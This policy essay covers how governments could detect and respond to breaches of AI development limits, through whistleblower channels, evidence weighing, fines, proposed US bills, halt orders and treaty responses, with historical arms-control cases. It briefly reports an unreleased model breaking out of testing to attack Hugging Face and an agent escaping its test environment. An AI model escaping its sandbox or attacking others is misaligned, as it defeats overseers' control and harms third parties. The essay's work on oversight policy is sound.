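
In 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. If they refused, they risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, refused to sign although nearly $2 million was at stake. OpenAI backed down after the press reported the terms.

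In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Kokotajlo was among them, and six signed anonymously. They wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because many of the risks that worried them came from conduct that was not yet illegal.

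The letter asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. It also asked them not to punish anyone who went public after other routes failed. That last request is the most contentious because a public warning reaches competitors as well as regulators.

The same gap affects employees who foresee an accident. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who realised before July 2026 that a model under test might break out and attack another company, as one did with Hugging Face. It is unclear whether existing law would have protected that employee for warning the government. A federal employee would have been in a stronger position, since federal staff have long been able to report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety.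 Grassley's bill would extend this standard to AI companies and add national security. The danger wouldn't have to be catastrophic, but a general feeling that AI is moving too fast wouldn't qualify.

Even with good protection, it can be hard to prove that a whistleblower was fired in retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and colleagues thinking of raising a concern may notice only that she lost her job.

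A binding limit on AI development would close part of the gap, because exceeding it would break the law. The proposed SAFE AI Act, for example, would let officials limit how fast a model's capabilities grow, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). An employee could then report a breach without having to show that it was dangerous.

### Reporting on one's own state

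If a government ran the third site, the engineer would risk prison as well as her job. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at the Dimona nuclear centre, gave the Sunday Times in London photographs and a description of Israel's bomb programme. Shortly before the paper published them, an Israeli agent lured him to Rome, where other agents drugged him and took him back to Israel. A court convicted him of treason and espionage in a closed trial. He spent 18 years in prison, more than 11 of them in solitary confinement, and after his release in 2004 Israel restricted his travel and his contact with foreigners.

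His evidence led experts to raise their estimates of Israel's arsenal, but no inspection followed. Israel had not violated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because it had never joined. About 150 people reportedly had access to the underground plant he described, which had operated for roughly 20 years. One report in those 3,000 person-years implies a p of around 0.03%, far higher than in the Soviet case. At that rate, 500 insiders would still give only about a 15% chance of a report each year.

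Baker and colleagues propose that an AI treaty require states to let their employees speak to inspectors. The state would regularly send staff to a nearby building that the inspectors had secured, because an encrypted message is not enough if the state controls the employee's computer and has a camera behind her desk. Everyone would stay for the same time, so the length of a visit would not reveal who had talked. If the state sent impostors or left important people out, the visitors could tell the inspectors.

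During a visit, an employee could check the parts of the state's declaration that concern her own work, on a computer screen hidden from both sides' representatives. She could notice errors in the declaration even if she knew of no violation. The two sides would agree beforehand which questions inspectors may ask, to keep the visits from turning into espionage. Inspectors would have to start with the most important staff, because some chip and cloud companies have around 100,000 employees.

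Inspectors could also interview employees who don't intend to reveal anything, since people who have agreed on a false story may contradict one another. Better lie detectors would make these interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing them because governments could abuse them. They treat national intelligence agencies as a separate layer that doesn't need the suspected state's cooperation. The Soviet defectors and the exiles who made Natanz public also acted without such cooperation.

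An employee who talks may need to leave the country. Baker and colleagues suggest asylum, and Beri and Baker suggest witness protection for people threatened with violence and S visas, which the United States gives to foreign informants. These offers are less useful to someone whose parents or children would have to stay behind. They can also damage relations between governments. Iran complained about the American reward for information on its nuclear programme, and a state under an AI treaty could call similar payments bribes for spies. Baker and colleagues admit that none of this may be enough against a government that selects loyal staff and divides up the work.

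### False tips, leaked secrets and distrust

Rewards encourage false reports as well as true ones. Beri and Baker argue that the number of false reports matters less than how often they succeed. If regulators regularly punish companies on false evidence, a company gains little by complying, since it may be fined anyway. An office that rejects false reports avoids this problem, but sorting reports takes staff. The SEC has 30 to 50 people to sift its tips, which meant about 500 to 830 tips per person in 2024. More than 14,000 of that year's tips came from two people.

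The chips bill would allow officials to bar anyone who repeatedly sends reports that aren't credible. Whistleblowers would have to submit information under penalty of perjury to receive a reward, and anyone who knowingly lied would lose the protection against retaliation. Officials can check a tip about a large data centre against power records, but a claim about what managers intended is harder to test. An informant can deceive even a serious government, as "Curveball" deceived the United States before the Iraq war.

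Rewards might also weaken the moral motives that most whistleblowers seem to have. Beri and Baker report that experiments testing this have had conflicting results, but they judge that the benefits of rewards outweigh the drawbacks.

Companies have good reason to worry about leaks, since a description of a new training method could be worth a lot to a rival. Reports to an official are much safer for companies than reports to a journalist. Federal law already protects an employee who reveals a trade secret to the government in confidence, but only if the purpose is to report a suspected violation of law. Baker and colleagues would let whistleblowers describe a violation and say where to look, but not hand over models, data or code. A trusted official channel may even reduce leaks, since people who get no answer tend to take their complaints further outside the company.

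The effect on trust inside companies is harder to judge. AI researchers share half-formed worries with colleagues, and they may do so less if any colleague could earn millions by reporting them. Managers might respond by telling fewer people about sensitive projects, which would also leave fewer potential whistleblowers. But most of the insiders in the drug company study had tried to fix the problem internally before going to court, which suggests that a company can keep many reports internal by taking them seriously. The chips bill encourages internal reporting by compliance staff and internal auditors, who in most cases could claim a reward only if they had told the company at least 120 days earlier. That delay gives an honest company time to correct a mistake, but it would also give Brockway two thirds of the time it needs to finish its run.

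## Judging a suspected breach and responding to it

A tip from Brockway's engineer, an odd power reading and a gap in the customs records are all signs that the company may have broken the limit. The authority has to decide whether these amount to proof, and what it may do until it has proof. Governments have acted both too quickly and too slowly in such cases. In 2003 they went to war in Iraq over weapons that did not exist, and in the following decade they argued for years about a missile while Russia deployed it.

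### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a country has 200 declared data centres, and two of them are breaking the limit. Inspectors have a method that catches 90% of breaches and wrongly flags 5% of compliant sites. On average it will flag 1.8 of the two violators and 9.9 of the 198 innocent sites. Only about 15% of the alarms are then true, although the method sounds accurate. In general,

share of alarms that are true = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

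Here b is the share of sites in breach, d is the share of breaches the method catches, and f is the share of compliant sites it wrongly flags. Compliant sites cause most of the alarms because they far outnumber the sites in breach.

Inspectors can make alarms more reliable by adding methods with the same error rates, but the results depend on how many methods have to agree.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Breaches caught, of 2 | Innocent sites flagged, of 198 | Alarms that are true |
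|---|---|---|---|
| One method | 1.80 | 9.9 | 15% |
| Either of two independent methods | 1.98 | 19.3 | 9% |
| Both of two independent methods | 1.62 | 0.5 | 77% |
| Two of three independent methods | 1.94 | 1.4 | 58% |
| Both of two methods with a shared weakness | 1.62 | 7.9 | 17% |

If inspectors act only when both methods agree, 77% of their alarms are true, but they miss 19% of breaches instead of 10%. Requiring two alarms out of three is a reasonable compromise for an authority that can run a third method.

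The last row assumes that the second method also wrongly flags four in five of the sites wrongly flagged by the first. This could happen if one method measures the power supply, the other adds up the declared computation, and inefficient software makes a company look suspicious on both. The second method then adds almost no evidence. A shared weakness can also help a violator. If one computer analyses the data from both methods, someone who tampers with it can defeat both.

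### Weighing different kinds of evidence

Evidence from people and instruments is easier to combine as odds. Before any alarm, the odds that a given site is in breach are 1 to 99. An alarm is 18 times as likely at a violator's site as at an innocent one (90% against 5%), so it raises the odds to 18 to 99, and a second independent alarm raises them to 324 to 99. If the second method finds nothing, the odds fall to about 2 to 99, or a chance of about 2%.

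Weaker evidence changes the odds less. Suppose 90% of guilty states would refuse to admit inspectors, but so would 60% of innocent states with secrets to protect. A refusal would then multiply the odds of guilt by only 1.5.

Governments often disagree about the starting odds. If one government believes that 20 of the 200 sites are cheating, it will calculate that a single alarm has a 67% chance of being true. Another that believes only two are cheating will calculate a 15% chance. Both calculations are correct, so better instruments may not settle the argument. The governments could at least agree in advance which methods to use and what result would justify an inspection.

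How sure the authority needs to be also depends on what it plans to do. If an hour on one chip is worth $2, a 30-day halt at a site with 50,000 chips costs $72 million. After one alarm there are 5.5 innocent sites for every violator, so a halt is worthwhile only if stopping one violator is worth at least about $400 million. After two independent alarms, that figure falls to $22 million. An order to preserve logs and saved weights costs far less, so the authority could reasonably issue one after the first alarm.

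### Iraq and the unreliable informant

Iraq had deceived inspectors about its weapons before 1991, which gave American officials a reason to suspect it. In 1991 it also secretly destroyed many chemical and biological weapons without keeping good records, so it could not prove they were gone. UN inspectors returned in November 2002 and carried out more than 700 inspections in 111 days. They found missiles that slightly exceeded the permitted range and began destroying them, but found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, told the Security Council there was no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later.

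The American claim that Iraq had mobile germ laboratories came mostly from one man, an Iraqi engineer code-named "Curveball", who had sought asylum in Germany and told German intelligence that he had worked on them. The Germans passed on his reports, but American officials did not question him before the war. When Secretary of State Colin Powell described the laboratories to the Security Council in February 2003, he cited four sources. Curveball was one, and another was a defector whom American military intelligence had already labelled a fabricator, but the analysts had missed the warning. A few days after the speech, inspectors visited a building that Curveball had said lorries drove through, and found a wall blocking the way. In 2011 he admitted that he had made the story up.

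Other evidence that seemed to support the case was less independent than it looked. For example, analysts had noticed more lorries at suspected chemical weapons sites, but a presidential commission concluded in 2005 that this was at least partly because American satellites had been photographing the sites more often.

Many officials also mistakenly took the lack of finds as a sign that Iraq was hiding its weapons well. Inspectors are more likely to find something where there is a large programme than where there is none, so hundreds of clean inspections should have made officials think a programme less likely, at least a little. After the invasion, an American-led survey found no stockpiles and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991. It also concluded that Saddam Hussein had wanted Iran to believe he might still have such weapons, which helps to explain why his government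 acted as though it had weapons to hide.

### Six years of argument over the 9M729

The dispute over Russia's 9M729 cruise missile went wrong in the other direction. The 1987 INF Treaty banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By the American account, Russia began flight tests in the late 2000s and disguised them using a treaty exception that let states test missiles meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. Russia first flew the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flew it less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each flight looked legal, but together they produced a mobile missile with a forbidden range. Brockway could have used the same trick when it split one training run into two.

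Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty had ended in 2001, so the United States had to rely on its own intelligence when it suspected Russia of testing a banned missile. It raised the suspected breach with Russia in 2013 and made the accusation public in July 2014, but did not name the missile until late 2017. By then, according to American officials, Russia had already begun to deploy it. The evidence came from secret sources, so the United States could publish little of it, and Russia could dismiss the accusation as vague. NATO's members jointly declared Russia in breach only in December 2018.

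Russia said the missile's range was 480 kilometres and accused the United States of its own violations, including placing launchers in Romania that Russia said could fire banned missiles. In January 2019, Russia displayed a launcher and the missile's container. American officials stayed away, arguing that nobody could judge a missile's range by looking at its container.

The treaty set up a commission to discuss such disputes, but the commission could not rule on them or impose a penalty. In August 2019, about eleven years after the first tests, the United States withdrew and the treaty ended. The treaty no longer limited American missiles, but Russia kept the 9M729 and could now deploy it openly.

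### Fines, halts and the loss of chips

A national authority has more options against a company. It can start with questions and visits, then order a halt, impose a fine, block the supply of chips or keep the company's models off the market. Most AI laws rely on fines. The table compares these fines with a hypothetical company's annual income of $50 billion.

| Law or bill | Largest fine | Compared with revenue |
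|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force | $1 million per violation | 0.002% of a year's revenue |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 0.006% of a year's revenue |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 3% of a year's revenue |
| AI Kill Switch Act, pending | $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order | 1.5% or 15% of each day's revenue |
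| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, pending | At least $1 million a day (a minimum) | At least 0.7% of each day's revenue |

The company would earn enough to pay SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million in about ten minutes. At $2 an hour for each chip, Brockway's run would use about $420 million of computing time, and the fine would add about a quarter of 1% to that cost. The EU's fine is large enough to matter, and the Commission can also restrict sales of a model or order a recall.

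No authority appears to have fined a frontier developer under any of these laws. California is seeking civil penalties in its lawsuit against OpenAI, but no court has ruled on the suit. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, but in a privacy case, and OpenAI said it would appeal.

Daily fines work better against a continuing breach, because each extra day costs the company more. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* describes the Risk Evaluation Act as a bill to create a mandatory federal testing programme in the Department of Energy. The Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow down or shut down their systems, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it covers only systems that companies offer to others. It also excludes incidents during structured testing. The Hugging Face attack,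 which helped prompt the bill, began in such a test with an unreleased model, so the bill would probably not have covered it. The bill would not cover Brockway's unfinished model either.

Blocking the supply of chips makes future training runs harder, but a company can finish the current run with the chips it already has. Officials may also act slowly. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Commerce Department agents investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, after which the case went to the Justice Department. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure.

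### Three bills that could stop a model

Three federal proposals from late 2026 would give the government power to block dangerous models. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, according to a 4 December Transformer article by Hashim and colleagues.

| | SAFE AI Act draft | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Two Democrats and a Republican in the House | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat |
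| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| How the government can stop a model | Block its release if it seems unacceptably dangerous, or issue an emergency halt | Refuse a licence to release it | Block a dangerous model, but without binding federal safety standards |
| Automated AI research | Limits on its pace and required human oversight | No direct limit | Disclosure and audits |

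The MONITOR Act, which Schiff announced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, comes closest to what the government already does informally. The White House has a voluntary review of new models before release. *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand's office, describes an August letter that criticised this oversight as unpredictable and its standards as opaque. A licensing law could require officials to publish the standards, but a licence to release a model would not restrict a company that keeps the model for its own research.

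The original FRONTIER Act of July went further on one point, as it would have let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties if the company disobeyed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Trahan has since revised the bill without the formal support of her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would override only state laws weaker than its own.

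The SAFE draft is the only one of the three that could limit development before a model is finished. CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, could hold companies to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". It could also require "meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Limits on inputs such as training computation would be easier to check than limits on capabilities, for the reasons behind the MIRI draft's choice of computation.

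The main weakness of the SAFE draft is that most of its measures would not take effect until 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in July 2028. Brockway could complete its run three times in that period, and if efficiency triples every year, the computation needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of about five. By comparison, the July version of FRONTIER gave officials 180 days to write its main rules, according to *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

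The commerce secretary would get the SAFE draft's emergency power almost immediately, but the embedded evaluators would presumably arrive later. Until then, the secretary would have to learn of any danger from company reports, leaks or an attack that had already happened. The sponsors intend the power for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", as Representative Sara Jacobs put it in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). A training run may not meet that test just by passing a compute threshold.

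None of the three is close to becoming law. President Trump has dismissed industry leaders' calls for regulation and could veto a bill. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but their 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate are well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override him. Amodei has also proposed letting the government block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Representative Greg Casar wants an outright ban on AI too powerful for people to control.

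A report published in November by California Governor Gavin Newsom's administration recommends giving officials the power to halt an AI model immediately if there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model. The order would apply while a court reviewed it, though the developer could ask the court to suspend it, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. The report also proposes a power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Both powers would need new legislation.

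### A halt order has to arrive in time

California's proposal to act first and hold the hearing afterwards suits AI because training runs are short. Suppose the first alarm about Brockway comes on day 80 of its 174-day run. A second method takes 30 days to confirm it, the company has 14 days to reply and a hearing takes another 30. The authority orders a halt on day 154. By then Brockway has used about 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly nine tenths of what it planned, and its saved weights have been trained far past the limit. The authority would then have to order the company to surrender or delete them, and could not be sure that nobody had kept a copy.

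If the authority could halt the run as soon as the second method confirmed the alarm, it would stop Brockway on day 110, with less than two thirds of the training done. About a quarter of such halts would affect an innocent company, so the law would need to provide a quick appeal and perhaps compensation.

Brockway finished its run 116 days after crossing the threshold. Inspectors spent almost as long in Iraq, 111 days, without settling whether it had banned weapons. The Commerce Department listed Megaspeed about 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to it. Company staff can act much faster. In September, OpenAI's staff stopped a training run about two hours after an agent escaped from its test environment. To act within days, an authority would need the legal power, technical contacts and evidence rules in place before a breach was suspected.

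### When the suspected violator is a state

In 1961 the American strategist Fred Iklé published an essay called "After Detection—What?" He argued that a government deciding whether to cheat cares less about whether others will notice than about what they will do. In simple terms,

expected cost of cheating = chance of detection × chance of a response × cost of the response

If a breach has a 90% chance of being detected, but a detected breach has only a 10% chance of drawing a response, a violator's expected penalty is 9% of the full penalty. Raising the chance of detection to 99% increases this to only 9.9%, while raising the chance of a response to 50% instead increases it to 45%. Most research on AI verification is about detection.

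The United States and China have only begun to discuss these questions. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Reuters reported. Beijing's statement called the latter the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November, but neither government appears to have announced an agreement on limits or on how to handle a suspected breach. The two countries have no common limit to enforce, so for now the channel can at most help them avoid mistaking an accident for an attack.

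Private talks can still resolve suspicions before they become accusations. Under the missile agreements of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a commission to discuss compliance in confidence. In 1975 American officials used it to ask about a Soviet air-defence radar that seemed to be tracking missiles during tests, and the activity soon stopped. The commission helped much less when American satellites spotted a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in 1983. The Soviet Union claimed it was for tracking objects in space, and did not admit until 1989 that it broke the 1972 treaty. By then Washington had made further arms agreements depend on the radar's removal.

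The United States could use chip exports to put similar pressure on China. According to Lau and colleagues, the US had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by May 2026, but none had shipped by then. A threat to stop deliveries would deter China only if it wanted the chips and expected to get them. The AI Overwatch Act would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. That would slow Chinese developers, but it would also leave the US unable to threaten a ban in response to a breach.

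Force is riskier and may not work. Bombing a data centre destroys the chips but not copies of the weights stored elsewhere. The 2025 attacks on Iran left inspectors knowing less about its uranium than before. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that major powers could deter one another by threatening to sabotage any AI project that sought dominance. Such threats could work without a treaty, but they would make false alarms much more dangerous. If 15% of alarms are true, a state that attacked after every alarm would usually attack a rival that had kept its word.

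A treaty could instead fix the first response in advance and make it easy to reverse. As with challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the response could go ahead unless a large majority of members quickly voted to stop it. For example, the treaty could suspend chip deliveries to a state that refused an inspection after two independent alarms, and resume them once the inspection had taken place.
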